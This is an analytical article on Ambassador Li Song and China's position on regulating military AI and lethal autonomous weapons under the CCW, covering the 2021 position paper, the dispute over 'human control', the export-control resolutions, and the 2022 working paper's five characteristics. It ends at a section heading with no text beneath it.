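# Ambassador Li Song and China's position on military AI and autonomous weapons

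## Who Li Song is and for whom he spoke

On 13 December 2021 Li Song, then China's Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs, presented a position paper on military uses of artificial intelligence to a conference of governments in Geneva. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2021), he called it China's first proposal to regulate military AI and the first of its kind under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons.

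Li is a career diplomat who has spent most of his working life on arms control. The UN Information Service (2023) outlined his career when he arrived in Vienna. A graduate of China Foreign Affairs University, he started in the foreign ministry's department for international organisations and conferences in 1992 and went to China's mission in Geneva for two years in 1995. In 1997 he moved to the ministry's Department of Arms Control, where he rose from third secretary to director. After three years at the UN mission in New York, he returned to the department in 2006 and became its deputy director-general. He spent twelve years there in all. He then worked outside arms control, at the mission to the European Union in Brussels (2012–2014) and as deputy head of the embassy in South Africa (2015–2018). He was next posted to Geneva, and in February 2023 he moved to Vienna, where he now works.

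### When he held the post

The UN outline is unreliable on Li's post in Geneva. It lists him as "Permanent Representative" there from 2018 to 2023, which would make him head of the whole Chinese mission. But the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) announced him as Deputy Permanent Representative and Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs, succeeding Fu Cong. Chen Xu headed the mission for nearly all of Li's time there, in post from 16 May 2019 according to UN Geneva's *Mission permanente de la République populaire de Chine*.

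The year he started is also doubtful. Xinhua's *Chinese president appoints new ambassadors* (2019) reported the appointment on 3 February 2019. Li was certainly at work by 26 March, because in a speech that May, *Remarks by H. E. Ambassador Li Song on Nuclear Strategy* (Li, 2019), he referred to what he had told a meeting in Geneva that day. The February notice reported a decision Beijing had already taken, so a start in January 2019 is possible. The "2018" may only reflect the end of his time in South Africa, though that is a guess.

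In 2018, China called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. A reader relying on the UN outline could credit Li with that call, but Beijing did not announce his appointment until 2019.

The end date of his term is also unclear. Li presented his credentials in Vienna on 28 February 2023, and Xinhua's *Chinese president appoints new ambassadors* (2023) reported the appointment on 17 March. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not announce a new disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, until 8 October, in *President Xi Jinping Appoints New Ambassadors* (2023). Chinese statements made in Geneva during those seven months cannot be attributed to Li merely because the ministry had not yet named his successor.

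Shen's successor, Li Chijiang, is easy to confuse with Li Song, because both are ambassadors who speak publicly about nuclear matters. Li Chijiang's appointment appears in a later notice also titled *President Xi Jinping Appoints New Ambassadors* (2026), which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs dated 28 August 2026. On 9 September 2026 Li Song opposed a resolution on Iran at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, according to Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026). Five weeks later Li Chijiang spoke about nuclear weapons in New York, and Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) called him simply "Li" after the first mention. From here on, "Li" means Li Song. He very probably still heads the Vienna mission in December 2026, since the September meeting is recent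 and his name is at the top of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China to the United Nations* page.

### Whose words they were

A disarmament ambassador is a specialist posted to Geneva to represent a government wherever states discuss limits on weapons. The blog biography of Liddle (2019), Li's British counterpart, lists the job's responsibilities as nuclear, biological and conventional disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation. The traditional centre of the job is the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum for negotiating treaties, which had produced none for over two decades when Li arrived. Military AI was one of many subjects Li covered. He spent much of his first year on nuclear weapons, and that December he addressed the members of the treaty against biological weapons.

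Li opened his December speech, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song at the 2019 Meeting* (Li, 2019), with congratulations "on behalf of the Chinese delegation". The phrase is routine but accurate, since governments send ambassadors to such meetings to state a national position. Li's instructions from Beijing are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them with his speeches. There is still good indirect evidence that he was stating China's position, and the best of it is in the wording.

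Xinhua reported Li as saying at the December 2021 presentation that AI was bringing "great opportunities as well as unforeseeable security challenges". Those words come from the opening sentence of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which the ministry put on its website the next day. Either Li was following the text, or the state news agency saw no need to distinguish his words from the paper's. Both explanations suggest that he was speaking for the government. On the day of publication, Wang Wenbin, a ministry spokesperson in Beijing, promoted the same paper to the press, as CGTN's *China calls for 'responsible' use of AI in military* (2021) reported.

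The wording of China's position stays with the office when the ambassador changes. In October 2025, almost four years after the 2021 paper, a different ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN committee in New York that military AI carried risks for "strategic security, rules on governance, and ethics", repeating the paper word for word (Shen, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*). He also said that regulation would build trust between countries, protect strategic stability, prevent an arms race and ease humanitarian concerns, which are the paper's four benefits in the same order.

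Li's formal statements are not good evidence of his private convictions, and his less formal appearances don't help much. In *China is a Trustworthy Partner* (2025), a magazine interview republished by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the interviewer asked how he would play his role in Vienna. Li answered that he and his colleagues would work to implement the four global initiatives proposed by President Xi. He may believe everything he said, but the interview cannot show whether he does.

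With twelve years in the arms control department, Li could well have helped to draft the paper he presented, and the ministry may have relied on his judgement of what other delegations would accept. No public document shows whether either happened. Once Beijing clears a draft, it is China's official position regardless of who wrote it.

Earlier disarmament ambassadors had also gone on to head China's mission in Vienna, so Li's move there does not show how his superiors rated his work on AI. Hu Xiaodi, disarmament ambassador in Geneva from 1999, became head of the Vienna mission in 2009, according to the UN Information Service's *New Permanent Representative of China Presents Credentials* (2009). Wang Qun, whom Li replaced in Vienna, had also held the Geneva post and then run the arms control department, according to the UN Information Service's *New Permanent Representative of China presents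 credentials* (2018).

### The rooms he spoke in

The CCW's full title refers to weapons that "may be deemed to be excessively injurious or have indiscriminate effects". The treaty is a framework whose prohibitions are in separate protocols, each covering one type of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. The treaty's members, called High Contracting Parties, meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. Li presented the position paper at the sixth Review Conference.

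Autonomous weapons came onto the agenda in 2013, when the members' meeting agreed to hold informal expert talks on them; Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the history. The official term is "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), which roughly means weapons that pick out and attack targets without a person intervening, though states have never agreed on a definition. Since 2017 the talks have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Any CCW member can take part, and most speakers are diplomats rather than technical experts. The Red Cross and campaign groups such as Stop Killer Robots also speak, but they have no say in the decision.

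A proposal in this system needs consensus twice. The GGE's mandate requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus" (United Nations, 2022) and then send that report to the members' meeting, which also decides by consensus. Neither body votes. The chair presents a text, and it stands if no delegation objects. If one does object, the chair can rewrite the passage, drop it or let the whole document fail. One government can block a text even if a hundred others support it, and it need not persuade anyone that its reasons are good. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), calls this an effective veto for every state.

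Under the consensus rule, the GGE of 2020–2021 could not agree on the report it was meant to prepare for the Sixth Review Conference, as Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* relates. The group's last session ended on 8 December 2021, five days before Li presented the Chinese paper. The rule also covers procedure. At the 2024 members' meeting, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the others accepted its restrictive reading of what non-governmental organisations may do. That argument took up nearly all of the first day, as it had the year before, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*.

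Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, objects strongly to the consensus rule, as the title of Varella's *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (2024) shows. Pakistan has defended the same rule at the Conference on Disarmament. In January 2019, its delegate argued that all the militarily significant states take part precisely because consensus lets them protect vital interests, and that politics, not procedure, had caused the deadlock (UN Geneva, *Conference on Disarmament Discusses Ways Toward Resuming Its Substantive Work*, 2019). Pakistan had its own interest in the rule, since it was resisting a treaty on nuclear material that it believed would endanger its security. Its argument still has some force for autonomous weapons, because a ban without the countries that build them would mostly restrain countries that are not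 building them.

For Li, the rule meant that China could submit an ambitious paper to the GGE knowing that no majority could turn it into an obligation China did not want.

In New York, by contrast, decisions are made by vote in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, which meets each October and includes every UN member. On 6 November 2025 it adopted a resolution urging the GGE to finish its work on the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, with 156 states in favour. By Mako's account, the United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained. In Geneva, American or Russian opposition alone would have been enough to stop it. A General Assembly resolution can show how many governments want something and can start a process, but it is a recommendation and cannot oblige a state to give up a weapon.

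### What is on the record, and in whose name

Li himself made some of China's statements on military AI. In a speech to the Conference on Disarmament fifteen months before the position paper, he listed AI among the technologies that some countries were turning to military use. The speech survives in Chinese as *中国裁军大使李松在日内瓦裁谈会9月8日全会上的发言* (Li, 2020). The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* quotes him directly on the December 2021 presentation. On 16 November 2022 he addressed the CCW members again, on the ethics of AI, and Xinhua (2022) reported part of what he said. Only material like this can be attributed to him without qualification.

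China is the author of the 2021 position paper, the ethics paper of November 2022 and the 2022 working paper that sorts autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, even where Li introduced them. "Li proposed" is therefore shorthand for "China proposed" when it refers to one of these papers. The working paper, China (2022), cites the position paper as an earlier Chinese proposal and welcomes the feedback on it, so the delegation evidently saw the two as one line of policy. The three papers are the most careful statements of that policy from Li's years and the right place to look for its exact terms.

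China's statements from before February 2019 or after Li left for Vienna, including the 2018 call for a ban and Shen's 2025 speech, help show whether the policy changed. The only thing they show about Li is how little of his language was his own.

Chinese delegates' spoken statements in the GGE are harder to attribute, because the written record often omits the speaker's name. For the three sessions of 2021, Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists more than a dozen Chinese interventions. Each entry gives only the country's name and "Mr." or "Ms.", and the page refers readers to the UN's digital recordings. The Chinese speaker on 3 December was a "Ms.", so she was not Li, but any of the others could be Li or a male colleague.

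First Committee speeches are easier to trace because the UN Digital Library (2019) ties each one to a numbered meeting record. For the GGE's 2025 sessions, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, offers machine-made transcripts alongside the audio, but the UN does not treat them as official. One such transcript from the United Nations carries a warning that its source recording has since been cut from three hours and fourteen minutes to nine minutes, so most of the text can no longer be checked against the audio. For the GGE in Li's years, delegations' papers survive as text, but the debate survives mostly as audio. Because chairs call on countries rather than people, a listener would often have to recognize Li's voice to credit a remark to him.

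## Li Song's case for rules on military AI, and the dispute with Western states

In his speech to the Conference on Disarmament on 8 September 2020, Li named AI only once, as part of an argument about new technology in general. He warned that some countries, seeking a military edge, were moving cyber, space, AI and biological technologies into their armed forces on a large scale, and even turning them into weapons. He said these technologies could upset the global strategic balance, create new risks of conflict, seriously harm human survival and development, and raise legal and ethical problems. He said more about cyberspace and outer space than about AI.

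His main remedy was what he called preventive arms control, which means agreeing on limits before a weapon spreads and armies come to depend on it. Governments would set up an authoritative body to review scientific developments and assess their military uses and risks, then negotiate international norms based on its findings. Because Li set no deadline, governments that wanted no rules could keep the body assessing for years, though those that wanted early rules could use it to start talks. He also asked for codes of conduct for scientists, citing the model code China had proposed for biologists.

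Li then called for export controls that would include every country and discriminate against none, to keep dangerous dual-use technology (useful to both civilians and armies) away from terrorists. He also condemned "technology decoupling" (one country cutting another off from its chips, software and research) and a "technology cold war" as bullying. He accepted export controls in principle but objected to those that a few states design and apply to everyone else. He did not name a country, but the United States was already restricting Chinese technology companies. In 2019 it had blacklisted SenseTime, China's largest AI company, so that American firms needed a licence to export to it, according to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from an American research organisation.

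### What China asked for in December 2021

The position paper that Li presented fifteen months later dealt only with AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs arranged it under eight headings, which include some demands that an outsider could at least try to check and some appeals that are impossible to check.

| Heading | More concrete demands | General appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | None | Major countries should be prudent and not seek absolute military advantage |
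| Military policies | None | Never use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony |
| Law and ethics | New weapons must comply with international humanitarian law | Put people's well-being first; observe national or regional ethical norms |
| Technological security | Weapons under human control; efforts to let people suspend them at any time | Make AI more secure and reliable; restrict military use of AI data |
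| Research and development | Humans bear final responsibility; accountability mechanisms; operator training | Show more self-restraint in research |
| Risk management | Regulation by tier and category | Avoid premature use of dangerous technology; limit its spread |
| Rules-making | None | Work towards a universal regime based on broad consensus |
| International cooperation | Developed countries help developing ones to govern AI | Remove barriers to technology; do not overstretch national security |

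The sentence on human control is the firmest and has no exceptions. The clause about suspending a weapon is weaker because it requires only efforts, so a state that tried and failed would still comply. China also wanted people to interact with a weapon throughout its life, but only as far as "necessary" given the combat environment and the kind of weapon. It defined none of these terms. Suppose an officer switches on an air-defence gun that then fires at incoming missiles by itself. The officer can switch it off but has no time to approve each shot. Governments could disagree about whether that is human control, and the paper gives no way to settle it.

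The GGE had already agreed on some of this by 2019. According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the group had accepted that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force, and that weapons need some human-machine interaction throughout their life cycle. China's demands on those points restated this consensus and extended it to military AI as a whole, but the group had reached no consensus on human control.

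Li was a little blunter when he presented the paper than the text was. "Countries, especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems," the South China Morning Post quotes him as saying. In the paper, China asked for prudence in military AI and self-restraint in AI research, without singling out weapons. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used nearly the same words as Li in a statement urging countries to show restraint in developing AI weapon systems.

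### The dispute over "human control"

In the GGE's 2021 sessions, delegations argued over whether the law requires humans to exercise "control", "judgement" or "involvement" when they use an autonomous weapon. Most wanted "control", but Bruun reports that Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that opposed it, and their opposition kept the term out under the consensus rule.

The United States held that existing law already governs these weapons, and that governments should clarify it and share good practice, preferably in a non-binding code of conduct. France, Japan, Russia and the United States argued that international humanitarian law does not expressly require human involvement in an attack, and that giving some tasks to machines could improve compliance. For example, if a machine can tell a tank from a school bus more reliably than a tired soldier can, requiring the soldier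 to make that judgment could lead to civilian deaths.

There is also a good argument for preferring "judgement" to "control". A requirement for control, taken literally, could outlaw homing missiles, which nobody steers after launch. Armed forces have used these missiles lawfully for decades because someone judged beforehand what they would hit.

Austria, Brazil and the Red Cross replied that complying with the law requires value judgements that people cannot delegate to machines. The duty of proportionality, for example, requires a commander to weigh expected civilian deaths against military gain. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and a commander who made it hours earlier cannot take account of a family that has since walked into the street. This argument seems stronger than the American one for weapons that search a wide area for a long time, but weaker for a missile that flies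 for thirty seconds.

China's wording put it on the side of Austria and Brazil, while Russia shared much of the US view that existing law was enough. On this question, China disagreed with a few Western governments and agreed, at least in words, with several others.

### "Absolute military advantage"

China named no country in the position paper, but two months earlier, in the *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion* (2021), its delegation in New York had accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military advantage". The accusation helps to identify the target of the phrase in the position paper, but it concerned nuclear weapons and missile defence, so it is not evidence of what the United States was doing with AI.

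China warns in the AI paper that a country with a large enough technological lead may feel free to coerce others, and that its rivals, fearing this, will arm faster and misread its moves. China tied this to sovereignty by opposing the use of AI advantages against other countries' "territorial security". Since Beijing regards Taiwan as its territory, Washington could read that clause as a demand to keep American AI out of a war over the island.

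The fear behind the charge is reasonable, but a rule against seeking a decisive lead would most restrict whoever is ahead, and China's own military writers wanted a lead too. In the issue that covered Li's presentation, CNA summarised an article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, which predicted that AI would cut the time for a command decision to seconds and that "decision advantage" would be a key to victory. The article also predicted that machines would gradually take the lead in carrying out operations, while humans would remain responsible for planning, final decisions and top-level control.

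Another article, on a Chinese military website, recommended that drones at sea be able to act independently if they lose contact with other forces. This is hard to reconcile with human suspension "at any time", because nobody can suspend a drone they cannot contact. The two articles are proposals by individual writers, not orders, and "act independently" might only mean flying home. Still, officers were publicly debating the kind of weapon that would test the paper's strongest demand.

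### Whether the paper would restrain China

Two weeks after the presentation, The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed the paper as "gibberish". The technology site complained that China had not restricted machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. It also quoted research analyst Megha Pardhi, who suspected that Beijing was talking about regulation because it feared it could not catch up, or lacked confidence in its own capabilities. The Takshashila Institution's *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, a short comment from an Indian think tank, gave the milder explanation that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible international player.

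The Next Web overstated its case. A weapon that nobody controls or can stop would fail the paper's test, which the site did not mention. The demands apply to every country, including China. A self-interested motive also does not make a rule a bad one. Countries that are behind often want limits that the leader would rather avoid, and Pardhi also thought a few common rules on AI weapons would be prudent. The code of conduct the United States preferred would not have bound anyone either.

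But the critics are right about the practical effect. China proposed no definition of control, no inspections and no duty to report, so each government would judge whether its own weapons complied. Both China and the United States could have met every demand, by their own judgment, without cancelling a single programme.

### Export controls and the peaceful uses resolution

The paper's passages on technology continue Li's attack on decoupling. China opposed "drawing ideological lines or overstretching the notion of national security" and wanted governments to remove "man-made barriers" in science. On 10 December 2021, three days before Li presented the paper, the US Treasury had sanctioned SenseTime for allegedly enabling abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang, CNA reported. The company called the accusations unfounded.

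The United States and China agree that the same chips and software can be used in hospitals or missiles. The United States restricts them for this reason. China argues that restrictions aimed at armies also hold back hospitals, and that the countries imposing them are protecting their lead.

China had already taken the general complaint to the First Committee that autumn, in a draft resolution on "peaceful uses" of technology. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text in *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021). The draft covers equipment and materials that have civilian uses but could also help a country build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and it does not mention AI. It expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and urged governments not to maintain restrictions incompatible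 with their obligations. It also asked the UN Secretary-General to collect every member's views and report a year later. China had 26 co-sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Ethiopia.

The committee approved the draft on 3 November 2021 by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions, and the full Assembly later approved it by 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2021* (2021). In both votes, opponents and abstainers together outnumbered supporters.

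The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand spoke against the draft, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 8 Drafts, Continuing Action Phase* (2021). The EU objected that China had set peaceful trade against export controls, when the controls make such trade safe. Britain saw no convincing evidence of undue restrictions and added that each state has the right to decide what sensitive technology it exports. The American delegate complained that China had not changed a word since first circulating the text. China's delegate maintained that it had considered and incorporated all the suggestions, which contradicts the American account unless China did so before circulating the draft.

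Geng Shuang, then China's deputy permanent representative in New York, argued that the control regimes were set up with good intentions but were "often abused", Huang reports in *Aukus in sights as UN backs China on peaceful transfers*. Some support came from outside China's usual backers. Singapore voted in favour because it found the text compatible with existing non-proliferation arrangements, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Singapore's Explanation of Vote After the Vote on L.55*, 2021).

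A year later Li introduced the follow-up draft himself. The United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports* summarises the exchange, which took place at the beginning of November 2022. Li said the world had for years paid too little attention to unreasonable restrictions on developing countries, and he called on all states to support the draft. The American delegate responded by citing the Secretary-General's report, which China's own resolution had requested. He said his delegation had read every national submission in it and found no example of export controls holding back a country's development, and that half the submissions rejected the resolution's premise. The EU also cited the report, and Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia joined the opposition. Pakistan, Iran and Brazil spoke in favour of developing countries' access to technology.

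Li and Western governments clashed directly in this exchange, but over export controls rather than AI weapons. The American reply was strong on that subject, because China had asked for evidence of undue restrictions and, by the American and European accounts, nobody had submitted any. It does not settle the argument over AI, because the report dealt with controls meant to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. On 7 October 2022, less than a month before the exchange, the United States had restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI, with the explicit aim of slowing China's military modernisation. Whether those controls are "undue" depends on how one weighs the military risk against the civilian loss, and submissions about nuclear and chemical trade are little help in judging that.

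In a note on the 2024 version of the resolution, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accepted that "necessary export control measures" serve non-proliferation and reduce security risks. Li had accepted the same in 2020. The remaining disagreement is over who decides which controls are necessary.

### Li's last statements on AI

Li (2022) devoted two sentences to AI in *Statement at the General Debate by H.E. Amb. LI Song*, a long speech to the First Committee on 11 October 2022. He warned against ignoring AI's security risks as its military uses spread. He endorsed "AI for good" and a leading role for the UN, and hoped for "governance frameworks and norms based on broad consensus". He did not mention human control or autonomous weapons.

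Elsewhere in the speech he attacked American missile defence, the submarine pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, and the plans of "a certain spacefaring country" to dominate space. He called for negotiations on a legally binding arms control agreement for space and dismissed partial measures as insufficient, whereas for AI he asked only for frameworks and norms.

Five weeks later, on 16 November, he submitted China's paper on AI ethics to the CCW's annual meeting. Li told the delegates that AI, "as the most representative disruptive technology", brought uncertainty and perhaps "fundamental ethical concerns", according to Xinhua. In the paper, China advised governments to plan for the worst case, set up early warning of ethical risks, protect personal data and compensate people whom AI products harm. China wanted an international agreement on AI ethics that would respect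 each country's own way of governing the technology. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development, repeating the earlier complaint about decoupling.

Most of China's proposals resemble consumer protection rules more than arms control. *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (China Justice Observer, 2022) has a misleading title, because its list of the paper's highlights mentions national defence only once, among the things that misuse of AI could affect. The one prohibition is circular. China asked governments to ban uses of AI that violate laws, regulations, ethics or standards, so a government that permits a weapon under its own law would have nothing to change.

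### The American declaration and the REAIM summits

In February 2023, as Li was leaving for Vienna, the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. China and the United States both endorsed its non-binding call to action. At the same summit, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of good practices. Dozens of governments have since endorsed the declaration, but China has not.

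The declaration's content does not obviously explain China's refusal. In it, governments undertake to train the people who use military AI and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, and China had asked for much the same in 2021. But the declaration was an American text that other states could sign, and China had said it wanted universal rules made through the UN. China did not endorse the "Blueprint for Action" at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, though the United States did. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country endorsed the final document. A preference for the UN accounts for only part of this record, because China had endorsed the document from the first summit, in The Hague, which was not a UN meeting either.

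At the UN, China has kept to the position it took when Li was ambassador. In its 2025 submission on military AI, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, it repeated its opposition to using AI to seek absolute military advantage and its call for human control of weapons. In June 2026 Shen Jian told a UN meeting on military AI that its use had become an "irreversible trend" in military affairs, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). China was asking armies to use AI responsibly rather than to do without it.

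Later that month Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that he still listed human control over the use of force among the principles on which countries broadly agree. The GGE could not agree on that phrase in 2021, so it has evidently become easier to accept, though countries may still disagree about what it requires. Geiss wanted Washington and Beijing to discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define. At the same event Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, argued that China and the United States, as the dominant AI powers, should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe. He does not speak for the government, and his proposal fits poorly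 with the universal, UN-led process that Li had asked for.

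## Which autonomous weapons China would ban

China told the GGE at its session of 25–29 July 2022 which autonomous weapons it would ban. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divided them into "unacceptable" weapons, which governments would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. China first circulated the paper in an unofficial English translation, and the UN issued the same wording as an official document on 9 August.

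It is unclear whether Li introduced the paper himself. The Group of Governmental Experts (2022) listed it in the session's official report without naming a Chinese delegate. Acheson's (2022) account of the first day's debate for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, attributed the Chinese remarks only to "China". The UN's *2022 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2022), a log of the speakers on the afternoon of 27 July, records China speaking twice, for about seven minutes in all, but does not name the speaker. Li had headed the Chinese delegation in 2019, according to the Group of Governmental Experts' (2019) list of participants, so he may have presented the paper.

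### The five characteristics

China defined unacceptable weapons by five basic characteristics, all from a paper it had filed in April 2018, ten months before Beijing announced Li's appointment. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) and the online essay *China's position on autonomous weapons* both quoted the earlier definitions.

| Characteristic | Definition in July 2022 | Wording in April 2018 |
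|---|---|---|
| Lethality | "Sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means" | Enough payload "for it to be lethal" |
| Autonomy | No "human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task" | The same |
| Impossibility of termination | Once the weapon starts, "there is no way to terminate the operation" | No way to terminate "the device" |
| Indiscriminate killing | The weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | The same, under the name "indiscriminate effect" |
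| Evolution | The weapon learns from its environment and can expand its functions "in a degree exceeding human expectations" | The same, but "in a way exceeding" them |

Both texts are translations, so the small differences between them may come from the translators. The purpose of the list did change. In 2018 China used it to define LAWS, so a weapon lacking one of the traits was not a LAWS and the GGE had no reason to discuss it. In 2022 China used the same list to pick out the worst weapons from a larger group, proposed rules for the others, and added that its two classes would not hamper further discussion of the definition. This opened more weapons to regulation but did not widen the ban.

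The definitions of autonomy and evolution are hard to apply. Autonomy depends on when a "task" begins. If the task includes an officer's decision to launch, no weapon that a person launches counts as autonomous. If it begins after launch, an ordinary homing missile does. Evolution depends on whose expectations count, since the engineer who built a system and the soldier who uses it will expect different things. China invited "more specific evaluation criteria" for both traits, saying the technology was still developing.

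### Why China opposed a general ban

Much of the technology in autonomous weapons also has civilian uses. China argued that governments would disagree more and achieve less if the discussion widened, so the GGE should concentrate on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload". China also thought autonomy had military value, because a weapon that depends less on people and outside support adapts better to a changing battlefield, survives longer and is more likely to complete the mission humans have given it.

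China then separated autonomy that contributes to a killing from autonomy that does not. It described a "killing chain" of observation, orientation, decision and action. It argued that autonomy outside that chain raises no humanitarian concern, however advanced the machine, and gave intelligence-collecting drones as an example. This is a poor example, because observation is the first link in China's own chain. If a reconnaissance drone mislabels a group of farmers as fighters, and an officer trusts the label and orders a strike, the farmers die because of the drone's error, even though it fired nothing. A drone that only navigates by itself would have been a better example.

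China argued that even within the chain, autonomy at some links need not make a weapon indiscriminate, so a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence and even restrict peaceful uses of the technology. Some weapons in service support this argument. The Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) describes one that delegates examined that year, a system for defending against rockets, artillery and mortars. It needed a high level of automation to react in time, but an operator supervised it and could intervene. A ban on autonomy at any link would deprive the people it protects of this defence.

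By July 2022, though, few governments were asking for anything so broad. Acheson reports that the vast majority of participants wanted to prohibit some systems and regulate others. They disagreed about which systems belonged in each group.

### The weapons China would allow

China defines an acceptable weapon as one that may be highly autonomous but is "always under human control". People can use it reliably and suspend it at any time, and it complies with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The suspension requirement is stricter than the one in the 2021 position paper, in which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked only for efforts to make suspension possible.

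China left regulation to each government. Most of the measures came from the 2021 position paper, including regulation by tier, training and "necessary" human-machine interaction, but governments would "decide on their own specific measures and implementation mechanism", taking into account the weapon, the enemy and the surroundings. Internationally, countries would hold exchanges through case studies and scenario workshops, and perhaps write a set of ethical norms, which China suggested doing first.

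Under this arrangement, two armies could buy the same drone and put it in different tiers. Stop Killer Robots objected during the July session that countries would interpret and apply national practices very differently. The campaign wanted a treaty with common limits on the types of target a weapon may attack and on how long, how widely and on what scale it may operate. A limit of, say, thirty minutes over two square kilometres gives a commander a clearer rule than "necessary" interaction does. China had a reason to want flexibility, since the right limit for an anti-missile gun would make no sense for an underwater drone, but a treaty could allow for this by setting several common limits for different kinds of weapon.

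### All five at once

China proposed a legal instrument, modelled on the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, for weapons "with all of the five characteristics" it had listed for unacceptable weapons. On 25 July, by Acheson's account, it insisted that the five must be taken together and that nobody could single one out, which ruled out extending the ban to weapons with only some of them. In the paragraph before the proposal, China had written that the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon "include but [are] not limited to" those five. But if a weapon must have every listed characteristic to be banned, adding a sixth would make the ban narrower.

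The following weapons are illustrations, invented to show how the test works. Each carries enough explosive to kill, and nobody approves its individual targets.

A loitering munition circles over an area, looks for a target and dives onto it. If its operator can recall it, the ban would not cover it. It is less clear whether the weapon counts as acceptable, because no recall order can take effect in the last second of the dive. Read literally, "at any time" would exclude this weapon and nearly every missile from the acceptable category.

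**A swarm that loses its radio link.** While the link works, someone can call the swarm off, so the ban would not cover it. If the enemy jams the link and the drones are designed to land, they have a built-in way to stop. If they keep attacking, nobody can stop them, and China did not explain whether to judge a weapon at launch or when it is hardest to stop. The swarm would still escape the ban if it attacked only military vehicles or did not learn. But it would no longer count as acceptable, and jamming is routine in modern war. China's paper does not include a rule suggested in the Group of Governmental Experts in 2018, that weapons must keep at least an intermittent communication link with the chain of command.

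**A drone whose targeting software is fixed before launch** falls outside China's definition because it does not evolve. The makers may have trained the software on millions of images, but the drone learns nothing in flight. It can still surprise its users, for example by mistaking an ambulance for an army truck in a country whose ambulances look different from those in the training images. Such a mistake does not meet China's definition, which requires the machine to become more capable than people expected. A manufacturer could also avoid the definition quite easily by having engineers retrain the software overnight on data from the day's flights.

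**An unstoppable weapon that does not learn.** China's ban would not cover a machine that has no operator or off switch and attacks anyone it detects, if that machine does not evolve. The machine is lethal, autonomous, impossible to terminate and indiscriminate, but the ban applies only to weapons that also have a fifth trait, evolution. It does not qualify as acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China did not say what governments should do about weapons that fit neither of its two classes. The law of armed conflict already forbids using this machine, because it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. It also forbids using any weapon with all five traits, since such a weapon is indiscriminate too.

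An autonomous drone that hunts only radar stations counts as lethal, because China defined lethality by payload, not target, and radar stations have crews. The ban would not cover it, because it does not kill regardless of target. China asked the GGE to distinguish anti-equipment weapons from anti-personnel ones, and offensive weapons from defensive ones, but neither distinction affects which of China's two classes a weapon belongs to.

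### Whether the ban would cover anything

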